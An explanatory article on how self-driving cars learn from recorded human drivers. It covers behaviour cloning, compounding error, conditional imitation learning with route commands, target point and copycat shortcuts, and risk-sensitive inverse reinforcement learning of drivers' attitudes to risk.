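# Learning to drive from human drivers with different destinations and attitudes to risk

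## How cars learn from human drivers, and how those drivers differ

Developers of self-driving cars often train them on recordings of people driving. This saves engineers from writing a rule for every situation on the road and gives the car many examples of ordinary, mostly competent driving. But the recorded drivers had their own destinations and drove at their own pace. If a car has to go straight on at a junction where every recorded driver turned left or right, some in a hurry and some not, what can it safely learn from them?

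Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024) use a junction like this as the motivating example for their method in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, which they then test in simulated traffic. The drivers' turns are no use to a car going straight on, but it can probably learn from the distance the drivers kept from other cars and their habit of staying in the correct lane. However, a recording contains all of this mixed together.

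A *demonstration* is a recording of what a driver saw and did, used for training. A *policy* is a rule, now usually a neural network, that turns what the car observes into a driving action such as a steering angle. *Imitation learning* means training a policy from demonstrations. A *reward function* is a numerical score for situations and actions, representing what a driver is trying to achieve. It might add points for progress along a route and subtract them for hard braking. The *target task* is the destination and priorities the car will have when it drives itself. At the junction, the target task is to go straight on, as cautiously as the developer has chosen.

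### Copying actions and inferring aims

The simplest form of imitation learning is behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to predict the driver's action from the driver's observation. In their survey of driver modelling, Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, give the quantity that training makes as small as possible. In slightly simplified notation it is:

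L(π) = (1/N) Σᵢ ℓ(π(sᵢ), aᵢ)

Here N is the number of recorded moments, sᵢ is the situation at moment i, aᵢ is what the driver did, and π(sᵢ) is what the policy would have done. The function ℓ penalizes the difference between aᵢ and π(sᵢ). For a continuous action such as steering, the penalty is typically the squared difference, so if the driver steered 4 degrees and the policy outputs 6, the penalty is (6 − 4)² = 4. Training adjusts the network until the average penalty is low.

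This formula has no term for crashes, destinations or traffic law. A policy scores well by doing what the driver did, so behaviour cloning copies the turn, the following distance and the occasional lapse of attention in the same way.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) works backwards from the driving to an aim. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a policy learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can from a reward function that somebody has written down. IRL starts with the driving and looks for a reward function under which that driving would have been a good choice. Rahmani and colleagues' version of the problem comes to this:

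choose r to maximise V(driver, r) − max over π of V(π, r)

V is the expected total reward of a way of driving under the reward function r. The second term is the value of the best possible policy, so the difference is never above zero, and it equals zero when no policy would do better than the driver. Many reward functions meet this condition, including one that gives zero reward to everything, because every way of driving is then equally good. IRL algorithms therefore need another principle for choosing among them. A common approach, maximum entropy IRL, models drivers as more likely to take routes with higher reward, without ruling out the others, and picks the reward function that makes the recorded driving most probable.

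IRL transfers the driver's purpose to the car, as far as the algorithm has identified it. This helps in situations that no driver demonstrated, because the car can work out which action would score best, but it can also give the car goals that were specific to the driver, such as a destination. For example, a reward function that explains a driver's left turns may well award points for ending up in the road on the left, and a car that maximizes this reward will try to get there too.

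### Destination, risk priority and skill

Drivers in a set of recordings can differ in their destinations and in their *risk priority*, meaning how much extra danger they accept in exchange for time, comfort or convenience. *PersonaDrive* (2026), a project that trains simulated drivers to follow a given style, starts from the observation that human styles range from conservative through neutral to aggressive. Drivers also differ in skill. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026), which proposes a method for learning from demonstrators of unknown ability, cites driving data from electric vehicles in which skill varied widely. It adds that demonstrators tend to be strong in some contexts and weak outside them, so a good motorway driver may drive poorly in a narrow street.

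These differences call for different treatment. A driver who turned left to reach another destination chose correctly for that journey, and the car only needs to know that the journey was different. A driver who pulled out into a small gap accepted more risk to save ten seconds, which the car's developer may or may not want the car to do. A driver who pulled out into the same gap after misjudging the speed of an oncoming van made a mistake by anyone's standards, including their own, and the car should not learn from it.

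Both drivers who pulled out leave much the same recording, though. Gavenski, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics*, define a demonstration as a state paired with the action taken in it, and point out that no one can observe a human teacher's internal state. The pair doesn't include the reason for the action. A driver who slowed down early on the way to a junction may have been about to turn, may have been cautious everywhere, or may have been lost. A car that is going straight on should copy the slowing only if caution was the reason and the developer wants that much caution.

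More data of the same kind does not obviously help, since a thousand recordings of drivers slowing early are as ambiguous as one. Other information can help, and some of it is already in the recording, because the rest of the trip usually shows which way the driver went. The driver's attitude to risk and level of skill are harder to infer. The *PersonaDrive* project asked people in advance to drive in a particular style, and collected 29,777 frames over 55 routes. Its paper criticizes earlier work for inferring style from ordinary driving, or for relying on a language model's assumptions about what an aggressive driver does. Giving instructions in advance establishes what the driver was trying to do, but people told to drive aggressively in an experiment may not take the same risks as people who are late for work.

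Lindner and colleagues represent each driver's destination and style together as an unknown reward function, which varies from driver to driver, and assume that all the drivers kept to the same safety limits. They treat a lack of skill as a driver's failure to do what is best for his or her own purpose. Their safety guarantee still holds in that case, as long as the driving was safe.

### Compounding error

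Even a car with the same destination, priorities and skill as the driver it learns from will copy that driver imperfectly, and its own actions determine what it sees next. If it drifts slightly towards the kerb, which the recorded drivers rarely did, the policy has few examples of how to steer back. It is then more likely to make a second mistake, which takes it even further from the situations in the recordings. Researchers call the mismatch between the training situations and those the policy meets *covariate shift*, and the resulting build-up of mistakes *compounding error*.

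Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) state the standard result in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. Suppose the policy picks a wrong action with probability ε in the situations the driver encountered, a trip consists of T decisions, and each decision carries a penalty between 0 and 1. Then the policy's total penalty exceeds the driver's by at most T²ε. The bound is tight in the sense that, for some problems, the extra penalty does grow with the square of the trip length.

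*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a short argument for why the loss can grow with the square of the trip's length. The chance that the first mistake comes at step t is ε(1−ε)ᵗ⁻¹. If the car never recovers, it fails on all the remaining T−t+1 steps. A longer trip has more chances for a first mistake and more steps that can go wrong after it.

If a policy errs once in a thousand decisions, this argument gives an expected loss of about 4.9 steps over 100 decisions and about 18.8 over 200, so doubling the trip nearly quadruples the loss. If the car could recover at once from every mistake, the expected loss would be 0.1 and 0.2 steps. The growth eventually levels off because a car cannot lose more steps than the trip contains.

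A real car can usually recover from one mistake, and the remedy proposed by Ross and colleagues relies on this. Their algorithm, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), lets the partly trained policy drive, asks an expert what the right action would have been in each situation it reached, adds the answers to the training data and trains again. The extra loss then grows roughly as uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can lose if the expert takes over straight afterwards, and ε now measures mistakes in the situations that the policy itself reaches. With u at 5 steps, the 200-decision trip loses about 1 step. *RoG-DAgger* (2026) applied a version of the algorithm to an already trained driving model and improved its performance on several benchmarks, though only in the CARLA simulator.

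*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that the performance lost by imitating a driver can grow in proportion to trip length rather than its square, even without an expert to consult during training. This holds when the driver always does the same thing in the same situation, the policy uses one rule for the whole trip, and training penalises the policy by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the driver's actual action.

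That analysis assumes the policy can match the driver's action exactly, which is reasonable for a choice among a few options but unrealistic for a steering angle. For continuous actions, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that error can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in systems that settle down by themselves after a disturbance. Their proof uses two possible systems that look the same in the demonstrations, although the correction that steadies one destabilises the other. The result covers policies that respond smoothly and predictably to the current situation. Policies that commit to several actions at a time can avoid this exponential growth, and so can ordinary behaviour cloning if the demonstrations are spread widely enough. The proof concerns worst cases in systems built to be difficult,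 so it does not predict the error rate of any particular car.

Differences between drivers make the problem worse in a way this theory does not cover. Compounding error starts with a mistake, but a car with its own target task can reach situations missing from the demonstrations even when it drives correctly. At the junction, the car has to cross the middle to go straight on, and none of the human drivers did that. DAgger would help only if the expert chose actions for a car going straight on, and those choices would still reflect the expert's own attitude to risk.

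### From ALVINN to end-to-end systems

The problem of destinations appeared in the earliest systems. In *ALVINN* (1989), Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University presented a small neural network, also called ALVINN, that steered a converted Chevrolet van. He trained the first version on 1,200 computer-generated pictures of roads, not on human driving, and it then drove the van at half a metre per second along a 400-metre path through woods on the campus. At a fork, the network could output two very different directions at once and swing between them.

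Pomerleau's follow-up, *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, introduced human demonstrations. He trained the network on about five minutes of a person's driving. A driver who keeps to the middle of the road never demonstrates how to get back to it, so he shifted each camera image sideways in software to make 14 more, each with a corrected steering direction. The van then drove at up to 20 miles per hour, its top speed. He left the choice of turns at intersections to route-planning modules that he was still developing.

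NVIDIA's system was much larger but had the same basic design. For *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) collected about 72 hours of driving from people asked to be attentive but "otherwise drive as they usually do". They trained a network of some 250,000 parameters to reproduce the drivers' steering by minimizing squared error, and again added shifted and rotated images to teach it to recover from mistakes. On a typical drive in New Jersey, the car steered itself about 98% of the time.

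The 98% figure leaves out lane changes and turns from one road to another. The team also kept only recordings of drivers staying in a lane, so differences in destination hardly arose. Most differences in risk priority were also absent, because the network controlled only the steering, and a driver's appetite for risk is more visible in speed and following distance. The result is good evidence that a network can learn lane-keeping from people, but it has little bearing on junctions, where a network that minimises squared error may average a left turn and a right turn into a path that nobody drove.

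Researchers have since given policies navigation commands as an extra input, and have moved from predicting a steering angle to planning a whole path from camera and other sensor data. Such systems are called *end-to-end* because one trainable model handles every step from sensor input to driving. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes imitation as a "policy bootstrapper" that gives the car a sound idea of normal driving but cannot by itself keep the car safe over long stretches in unfamiliar conditions. The survey lists three weaknesses of imitation, which are dependence on costly and sometimes flawed demonstrations, covariate shift, and the scarcity of dangerous events in ordinary recordings, but it does not list good driving with a different purpose.

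They recommend starting with imitation and refining the policy with reinforcement learning, supported by generative models that can, for instance, create rare scenes for practice. Reinforcement learning again requires someone to write a reward function, and Xu and colleagues warn that combining safety, comfort, efficiency and obedience to the rules into one number can distort the result.

Companies combine learning and hand-written rules in different ways. According to Claims Journal's *Wayve Courts Automakers With AI Driving System That Learns Like Humans* (2026), the London firm Wayve uses an end-to-end system, and Tesla switched to one a few years ago. Waymo combines end-to-end learning with hand-written rules and detailed maps, which it still considers necessary for safety. Eiichi Akashi, the technology chief of Nissan, a Wayve customer, calls Wayve's system the most advanced but finds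 it hard to see how it reaches its decisions. This makes it hard for a developer to check whether a car slows early at junctions because the drivers it learned from were cautious or because they were about to turn.

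## Drivers with different destinations: conditional imitation learning

Suppose that half the recorded drivers at a fork steered 30 degrees to the left and half steered 30 degrees to the right, and that the road ahead looked the same to all of them. Behaviour cloning with squared error has to settle on one steering angle, x, for that view. Counting right as positive, the average penalty is:

½(x − 30)² + ½(x + 30)² = x² + 900

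This penalty is lowest at x = 0. Matching either group of drivers would give a penalty of 1,800, so training pushes the policy to steer straight ahead, which no driver did, into whatever separates the two roads. The mean of the drivers' steering angles always minimizes squared error. If 70% of the drivers had gone left, the best angle would be 12 degrees to the left, which no driver chose, and more recordings would only make the estimate of that wrong angle more precise. Penalizing the absolute difference instead of its square doesn't solve the problem. With the drivers evenly split, every angle from 30 degrees left to 30 degrees right has the same penalty, so training doesn't favour the turns drivers made over the angles in between.

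A policy can avoid the average by outputting a probability for each possible steering angle. Trained well, it would give half the probability to the left turn and half to the right, and a car that draws from those probabilities would take a turn that people took. But its destination would be random, and on a route with ten such forks it would get every turn right only about once in 1,024 trips. Codevilla, Müller and colleagues (2017) wrote that such a car would "wander the streets, making arbitrary decisions at intersections". Their paper, *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning*, introduced what is now the usual remedy.

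### Adding the driver's route to the training data

Behaviour cloning assumes that the driver's action a depends only on the observation o. Codevilla and colleagues added a term h for the driver's internal state, which includes the destination, so that a = E(o, h), where E is the driver's way of choosing actions. Nobody can record all of h, but a driver can indicate part of it with a command c, such as "turn left at the next intersection". The policy F then receives the command along with the observation, and training minimizes:

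Σᵢ ℓ(F(oᵢ, cᵢ), aᵢ), where ℓ = (steering error)² + λ(acceleration error)²

The number λ sets how much acceleration counts relative to steering. At the fork, the driver steers 30 degrees left in every example labelled "left" and 30 degrees right in every example labelled "right", so the policy can now match both groups with no error. When the car drives itself, a passenger or a navigation system supplies the command.

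The researchers used four commands: follow the road, turn left, go straight and turn right. During recording, the driver pressed a button on the steering wheel when the next turn became clear, much as drivers use indicators.

They compared two network designs. In the *command input* design, separate modules process the camera image, the car's speed and the command, and the final layers combine the results. Nothing forces those layers to use the command. In the *branched* design, the image and speed pass through shared layers, and the command then selects one of several output modules, each trained only on moments with its own command. This guarantees that the command has an effect, but it requires a short, fixed list of commands.

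For the main experiment, the team recorded two hours of human driving in one town of CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. During about 12 minutes of this, they made the steering drift and kept only the driver's corrections as training material, so that the policy would have examples of recovering from its own errors. They then set each policy 50 journeys of at least a kilometre in the training town and 50 in a town it had never seen. A journey counted as a success if the car reached its destination in time. Codevilla and colleagues reported these results:

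| Policy | Journeys completed, training town | Journeys completed, new town | Km between infractions, training town | Km between infractions, new town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No command | 20% | 26% | 5.76 | 0.89 |
| Arrow pointing to the destination | 24% | 30% | 1.87 | 1.22 |
| Command input | 78% | 52% | 3.97 | 1.30 |
| Branched | 88% | 64% | 2.34 | 1.18 |
| Branched, without the drift corrections | 56% | 22% | 1.31 | 0.54 |

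The car reached its destination far more often when the policy was given a command. The policy without one drove furthest between infractions in the training town, but the researchers call this misleading because that policy could take the easiest way through each junction. A car driving to a set destination also has to make the difficult turns.

The arrow barely helped, although it was always accurate. The network did not learn to convert a direction into a series of turns, and the car eventually left the road on a short cut toward its goal.

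The team repeated the comparison with a one-fifth-scale truck in a residential area, on a route with 14 intersections. The truck had learned from two hours of remote-controlled driving. Over three runs, the branched version missed no turns and needed an average of 0.67 human interventions per run. The command input version missed 11.1% of turns and needed 2.33 interventions. Without the drift corrections, the branched version needed 8.67 interventions.

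These tests were small by current standards, and they didn't cover the method's dependence on somebody having demonstrated each command. At a junction where every recorded driver turned left or right, the "straight" module has no examples to learn from and depends on other junctions where people did go straight on. The branched policy's fall from 88% to 64% in a new town gives a rough idea of how much performance can suffer on unfamiliar streets.

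### Target point bias

Many later systems in CARLA replaced commands with *target points*, which are map coordinates along the car's intended route, placed mid-lane and about 30 metres apart on average. In *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models*, Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger (2023) trained the same network with each kind of instruction and tested it in closed loop, where the policy drives and its actions affect what happens next. With commands, the car completed an average of 56% of its route and left the route 0.86 times per kilometre, while with target points it completed 84% and never left the route.

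The researchers traced the improvement to a shortcut the network had learned. When they forced the car out of its lane, into situations missing from the training data, its planned path bent towards the nearest target point. The expert's path in the training data always ran through these points, so steering towards them had always been correct. The points were meant to convey a destination, but they also indicated where the lane was, so steering towards each one brought the car back to the middle of the lane and cancelled the steering errors it had built up.

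This tendency to steer at the next point and neglect the road is called *target point bias*. It becomes dangerous when the next point lies beyond a bend, because the car may cut the corner and enter the oncoming lane. Jaeger and colleagues traced part of the problem to a step that averaged the network's features over the whole scene, which discarded information about where things were. Replacing it with a step that kept this information roughly halved collisions with fixed objects, from 1.04 to 0.55 per kilometre. Adding shifted and rotated camera images to the training data reduced them to 0.10.

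But the bias remained after these changes. *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025; published at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026) started from a later version of the same model and found two common failures, even in clear weather and light traffic. If the target point was far away or in an odd position, such as behind the car on a roundabout, the planned path became incoherent. If the point was in the next lane, the car steered sharply towards it regardless of the vehicles around it.

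Nguyen and colleagues identified two causes. A single point gives too little information about a manoeuvre with several steps, such as changing lanes before a turn. The network also received the point late, in a small module that adjusted the path after most of the scene processing was done, so the point could override what the network had inferred about the road. They removed that module and fed the point in alongside the scene information, then supplied three points (the previous, current and next) instead of one.

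They report the results as a *driving score* out of 100, which multiplies the share of the route completed by a factor that shrinks with every infraction. On Longest6 v2, which has 36 simulated routes of about two kilometres, moving the target point raised the score from 34.1 to 40.7, and adding the other two points raised it to 42.1. The second gain is smaller than the variation between training runs, but it was clearer on the 220 much shorter routes of Bench2Drive, where the score rose from 87.3 to 89.3. The car also strayed from its route more often, because it no longer snapped back to the target points after an error.

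With more training data, extra sensors and a larger network, the final model scored 62 on Longest6 v2, against 23 for its predecessor and 73 for the rule-based program it learned from. On Bench2Drive it scored 95. Both tests use towns that appear in the training data. On routes averaging 12 kilometres in a town absent from the training data, the model scored only 4.0 on a distance-adjusted version of the measure, while a rule-based driver with direct access to the simulator's data scored 58.5. So reducing target point bias made the car much better at following a route, but it was still far from reliable in a new town.

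### The copycat problem

The car's own recent motion can provide another shortcut. Suppose a policy makes ten decisions a second, and a recorded driver brakes once in a minute, for three seconds. Predicting that the driver will repeat the action from a tenth of a second earlier is right for 598 of the 600 decisions, and wrong only when the driver starts and stops braking. But a policy that has learned this rule repeats its own previous action when it drives, so it never starts to brake.

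This is the *copycat problem*, also called the inertia problem and causal confusion. *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (2022) gives the example of a car that meets a pedestrian and brakes late or not at all. The policy's error is low on both its training data and held-out recordings, so the usual test for overfitting does not catch the problem.

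*Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (2021) points out that hiding past actions from the network isn't enough, because it can infer them from a series of camera images. Using only one image would prevent that, but a single image does not show how fast other vehicles are moving. *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025) describes an earlier compromise of deleting the car's past positions from half the training examples. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) proposed an adversarial training method that greatly reduced the problem in six standard control tasks, but the improvement was not significant when the policy worked from images, as most driving policies do.

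A recent open driving model, py123d_garage, deals with both short cuts by withholding the inputs that make them possible until late in training. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) describes how this works. KE:SAI is a research organisation to which several of the LEAD researchers belong. The model receives a front camera image from the present and another from one second earlier, the car's speed, and up to three target points between 40 and 80 metres ahead. It learned from about 1,800 hours of public driving data, in three stages:

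1. The network learns to recognize roads and objects, without the car's speed or any target points.
2. A planning module is added and receives the car's speed. The policy learns to drive, but still without a route.
3. The planner receives target points, but each one is deleted with a probability of 91%. All three are missing in 0.91³, or about 75%, of examples, so the planner still has to rely mostly on the camera.

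The second stage brings back the averaging failure, because the policy sees drivers going both ways at a fork but has no input that explains the difference. KE:SAI therefore uses a diffusion planner, which generates a path from random noise and can in principle learn several possible paths and choose one. Target points are then added to specify which path to take. With the same amount of computing, adding target points later worked better than supplying them to the planner from the start.

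The finished model did better than NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 in AlpaSim, a closed-loop simulator that renders new camera images after each action. NVIDIA had trained Alpamayo 1 on 80,000 hours of driving. The test compared whole systems, so it doesn't show how much of the advantage came from reducing either shortcut.

Closed-loop tests matter here because comparing a planned path with a recorded one can reward the wrong behaviour. KE:SAI's *Making Progress Measurable* (2026) gives the example of a driver recorded at 100 km/h. A plan that stays in the lane at 70 km/h is on average 18.75 metres from the recording, while one that swerves off the road at full speed is only 0.90 metres away. A simplified version of KE:SAI's safety and progress score gives the slower plan 0.70 and the swerve zero. The slower plan presumably loses 0.30 for making less progress, so the formula includes a judgement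 about how much speed is worth.

### What a route label leaves out

The driver in Codevilla and colleagues' simulator tried to avoid collisions and kept below 60 km/h, but ignored traffic lights and stop signs. None of the four commands could represent this behaviour. A policy told to go straight on was copying a driver who ran red lights. The published infraction figures counted only collisions and departures from the lane, so they would not have revealed the problem.

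The averaging failure can recur under a single command when drivers with the same destination take different risks. Suppose several drivers are waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic. The next car is four seconds away, and they have to travel 10 metres to get clear of it. Half of them accelerate at 2 m/s² and are clear in about 3.2 seconds. The other half wait. Both choices are safe, and every example is labelled "left". A policy trained with squared error would accelerate at the average, 1 m/s². At that rate it would need about 4.5 seconds and would still be in the way when the oncoming car arrived. In practice it might speed up once it was moving, since its situation would then resemble that of the drivers who went, but it would already have lost time. A policy that outputs probabilities would avoid this compromise but would go or wait at random.

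Averaging speeds can also make a car safer. Jaeger and colleagues trained a model on a rule-based driver that used only four target speeds, between 0 and 29 km/h, but the model drove at every speed in between. It slowed down near a cyclist who might cut in, because both stopping and continuing were plausible. When a version of the model had to choose the single most likely speed, it hit other vehicles 1.25 times per kilometre. Weighting the speeds by their probability reduced this to 0.83. The averaging made the model more cautious, but how cautious depended on how often the demonstrator had slowed down in similar situations, not on a level of risk that anyone had chosen.

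The LEAD study includes a nearly controlled test of how much the demonstrator's caution matters. Before changing how their model handled target points, Nguyen and colleagues changed only the program that demonstrated the driving, keeping the network, its route input and the amount of data the same. The original program knew the exact position and speed of every vehicle, including hidden ones, and could safely leave very small margins. They limited the new program to what the learner's sensors could detect and made it brake near visible hazards, slow down at night and in heavy rain, and leave more room for oncoming traffic when turning.

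The learner's score on Longest6 v2 rose from 22.5 to 34.1, a larger gain than from either of the later changes to the target points. On Bench2Drive it rose only from 83.6 to 84.9. In an example on the *LEAD* project page, a policy trained on the more aggressive driving brakes too late and hits a pedestrian in clear conditions. The experiment changed the demonstrator's knowledge and caution together, so the effect of caution alone is unknown. Nguyen and colleagues also leave open whether the result applies to human demonstrators. Still, the cars drove very differently with identical route information.

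In principle, a developer could label the driver's attitude to risk as well as the route, since Codevilla and colleagues' h covers everything in the driver's mind that affects the action. But attitude to risk is harder to label, because a recording shows it much less clearly than the route.

Some systems set the car's priorities while it drives, separately from its route. *Driving on Registers* (Kirby, Boulch and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that proposes several paths and predicts separate scores for qualities of each one, such as safety, comfort and efficiency. Changing how much each score counts changes the car's behaviour without changing its route. The model learns the scores from an automatic evaluator, so somebody has to define good driving beforehand. Tesla's speed profiles also let the user choose the car's pace. Neither control helps a developer identify which recorded drivers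 were in a hurry.

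## Drivers with different attitudes to risk: risk-sensitive inverse reinforcement learning

Drivers vary widely in how much risk they take. In the summer of 2025, the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a US non-profit, surveyed 2,699 people who had driven in the previous 30 days (Zhang and Steinbach, 2026, *2025 Traffic Safety Culture Index*). Over those 30 days, 52% had never gone 15 mph over the limit on a freeway, 35% had done so once or a few times, and 13% fairly often or regularly. Some 22% had switched lanes quickly, followed another car very closely, or both, and 28% had driven through a light that had just turned red when they could have stopped safely.

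People may under-report their own speeding, but official British figures also show a large split. According to *Vehicle speed compliance statistics for Great Britain*, when traffic was flowing freely in 2024, 43% of car drivers exceeded the limit on 30 mph roads and 44% on motorways, but only 9% on single carriageways with the national speed limit. So the amount of speeding in a set of recordings probably depends on the roads as well as the drivers.

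The mix of drivers seems fairly stable. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *2024 Traffic Safety Culture Index* (2025) grouped US drivers by their habits over six years. Safe drivers were always the largest group, but the "Speeding Drivers" group stayed between 23% and 27%. A developer who records a cross-section of drivers will therefore collect plenty of fast driving.

### Why a higher crash cost is not the same as caution

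Most IRL methods assume that drivers are *risk-neutral*, meaning that they choose the action with the lowest expected cost. An action's expected cost is the sum of the costs of its possible outcomes, weighted by the outcomes' probabilities. (A cost is a reward with the sign reversed.) A risk-neutral driver will accept a small chance of disaster whenever the time saved outweighs it on average.

Suppose a driver is waiting to enter a gap in traffic. Entering saves 10 seconds, a cost of −10, unless it causes a crash, which costs 500. Waiting costs 0. If the chance of a crash is 1%, which is far too high for real traffic but keeps the arithmetic simple, the expected cost of entering is:

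0.99 × (−10) + 0.01 × 500 = −4.9

This is below zero, so a risk-neutral driver goes. A more cautious driver might consider only the worst 10% of outcomes. The crash fills one percentage point of that tenth and successful entries fill the other nine, so the average is:

(0.01 × 500 + 0.09 × (−10)) / 0.10 = 41

That is much worse than waiting, so the cautious driver waits. This average of the worst outcomes is usually called *conditional value at risk*, or CVaR.

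Now suppose a developer fits a risk-neutral model to the cautious driver. The model can explain the waiting only by a higher crash cost. Anything above 990 will do, so say the developer ends up with 1,000. The car then waits at this gap, as the driver did, but it behaves differently at a gap where the chance of a crash is 0.5%:

| Chance of a crash | Risk-neutral driver, crash cost 500 | Cautious driver, crash cost 500 | Risk-neutral model, crash cost 1,000 |
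|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −4.9: goes | 41: waits | 0.1: waits |
| 0.5% | −7.45: goes | 15.5: waits | −4.95: goes |

The model matched the only decision it had seen and then took a risk that the driver would have refused.

More observations would help. The cautious driver enters once the chance of a crash falls below about 0.2%. A risk-neutral driver with a crash cost of 5,090 has the same threshold, so a model fitted to many such gaps would learn a cost close to that and predict the driver's choice correctly at each one. Fitting is harder when one cost has to explain behaviour both with and without uncertainty. Some drivers drop back when the car ahead might brake, then close up again once it is clear what that car is doing. If cost rises gradually as the cars get closer, a weight large enough to explain why they drop back would also tend to keep them back afterwards.

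### Coherent risk measures

Majumdar, Singh and colleagues proposed a way to infer a driver's costs and attitude to risk together in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Coherent Risk Models* (2017). They worked with a broad family of risk formulas that includes CVaR, so that they didn't have to assume drivers use any particular one.

A *risk measure*, ρ, turns an uncertain cost Z into a single number. The measure is *coherent* if it follows four rules:

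- If Z never costs more than Z′, then ρ(Z) is no greater than ρ(Z′).
- Adding a fixed cost to every outcome raises ρ by that amount.
- Multiplying every cost by a positive number multiplies ρ by the same number.
- ρ(Z + Z′) is at most ρ(Z) + ρ(Z′), so combining two risks never makes them worse than the two taken separately.

Expected cost follows all four rules, and so does CVaR. Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017) define CVaR for continuous costs in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, an extended version of the same work:

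CVaR_α(Z) = E[Z | Z ≥ v]

Here v is the cost that Z reaches or exceeds with probability α. Setting α to 1 includes every outcome and gives the ordinary expected cost, while a smaller α concentrates on worse outcomes. The cautious driver at the gap has an α of 0.1.

A theorem from the mathematics of finance gives every coherent risk measure a second form, at least when the number of possible outcomes is finite:

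ρ(Z) = max over q in P of E_q[Z]

P is a set of probability distributions called the *risk envelope*. The driver behaves as if any distribution in the set could be the true one, and judges each action by the least favourable. For the driver at the gap, the envelope includes crash probabilities up to ten times the real one. If the real probability is 1%, the least favourable is 10%, and 0.10 × 500 + 0.90 × (−10) comes to 41, as before. A driver whose envelope contains only the real probabilities is risk-neutral, while one whose envelope contains every possible distribution judges each action only by its worst outcome.

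Most drivers don't know the probabilities, and this form covers them too. Majumdar and colleagues illustrate the difference between known and unknown probabilities with the Ellsberg paradox. People who can win $10 for drawing a red ball tend to choose an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls over one whose mix of red and black they don't know. They still choose the first urn when black wins instead. A set of possible estimates of the second urn's contents can explain both choices, but no single estimate can.

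### Inferring costs and risk attitude together

If the costs are known, the algorithm starts with an envelope that contains every possible distribution and shrinks it with each recorded action. It assumes that the driver chose the best available action by their own standards. It then solves a linear program (a standard optimization problem that computers solve quickly) to find an upper limit on how costly the action could have seemed, and removes the distributions under which the action would have cost more. If the assumptions are right, the remaining envelope always contains the driver's true one, so any error in the estimate is towards too much caution. In a synthetic test with three possible disturbances, about 20 observed decisions were enough to recover the envelope closely.

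Usually the costs are unknown too, and they are hard to separate from the probabilities because the driver's choice depends on the product of the two. At the gap, doubling the crash probability in the driver's calculation has much the same effect as doubling the crash cost. For single decisions, Majumdar and colleagues avoid the problem by estimating the products directly, which is enough to predict actions of the same kind.

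Uncertainty rises and falls over the course of a drive, so the method splits driving into "react" phases, just after another car has shown what it is doing, and "prepare" phases, just before its next move. Little uncertainty remains in a react phase, so ordinary IRL can estimate the driver's costs. The algorithm then holds those costs fixed and infers the risk envelope from how the driver prepared.

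This split could in principle let a car developer keep a driver's inferred costs, such as a dislike of sudden acceleration, while replacing the driver's attitude to risk with a more cautious one. Majumdar and colleagues tested whether their method could predict and mimic individual drivers, but did not test this substitution.

### The driving game

Ten people took part in their experiment. Each used a joystick to steer a car behind a leader in a simple simulation. Every two seconds, the leader began a two-second manoeuvre chosen at random from five. The probability was 65% that it kept its normal speed of 20 m/s, 30% that it moved sideways, and 2.5% each that it sped up by 5 m/s or slowed down by 7.5 m/s. Participants knew the five manoeuvres but not the probabilities, and a bar on the screen counted down to the next manoeuvre. They earned more points for staying closer to the leader and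 expected a large penalty for passing it.

Some participants dropped well back just before each manoeuvre and closed up afterwards, while others stayed close throughout. The researchers fitted a risk-sensitive and a risk-neutral model to one minute of each person's driving and used both to predict another minute. The risk-sensitive model predicted the distance between the cars more accurately for eight of the ten participants, by about 30% in the best case. For the most cautious participant, the risk-neutral model failed to predict most of the dropping back.

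But the overall advantage was small. The published error scores averaged 5.85 for the risk-sensitive model and 5.96 for the risk-neutral one across all ten participants, an improvement of about 2%. This was mainly because the risk-sensitive model's error was twice as large for one participant (11.6 against 5.6). The algorithm had ruled out hardly any distributions for this person, so it predicted extreme caution. Majumdar and colleagues suggest that it may have needed more data. Without this participant, the average improvement is about 13%.

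Singh and colleagues ran a more realistic version, again with ten participants, using a commercial driving simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. The leader now chose a manoeuvre every 1.5 seconds, with a 30% chance each of keeping going, accelerating or braking, and a 10% chance of changing lanes. The researchers also replaced the step-by-step elimination of distributions with a method, modelled on maximum entropy IRL, that estimates the costs and the envelope together and allows for some imperfect choices.

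The results were more consistent, with the risk-sensitive model predicting the distance to the leader better for all ten participants, by between 2.6% and 22.0% and by 10.6% on average. The biggest gains were for people who seemed most averse to risk or to unknown probabilities. One of them stayed about six car lengths behind the leader on average, while a participant the researchers classed as risk-neutral stayed about three behind. The first drove as if the chance of the leader braking were between 50% and 85%, when it was 30%.

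For this driver, the risk-sensitive model made its worst errors when the cars were five or six lengths apart and the risk was low. In one case where the cars were less than four lengths apart, it gave a probability of about 0.89 to the braking that followed, while the risk-neutral model gave a higher probability to closing the gap. This result matters more for safety than the average improvement, although it comes from one participant.

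Singh and colleagues also checked whether different costs alone could explain the improvement. For the same driver, the two models inferred similar cost weights overall, but the risk-sensitive one predicted the following distance 22% better. They conclude that a model needs both costs and a risk measure. However, the risk-sensitive model gave about twice as much weight to staying behind the leader.

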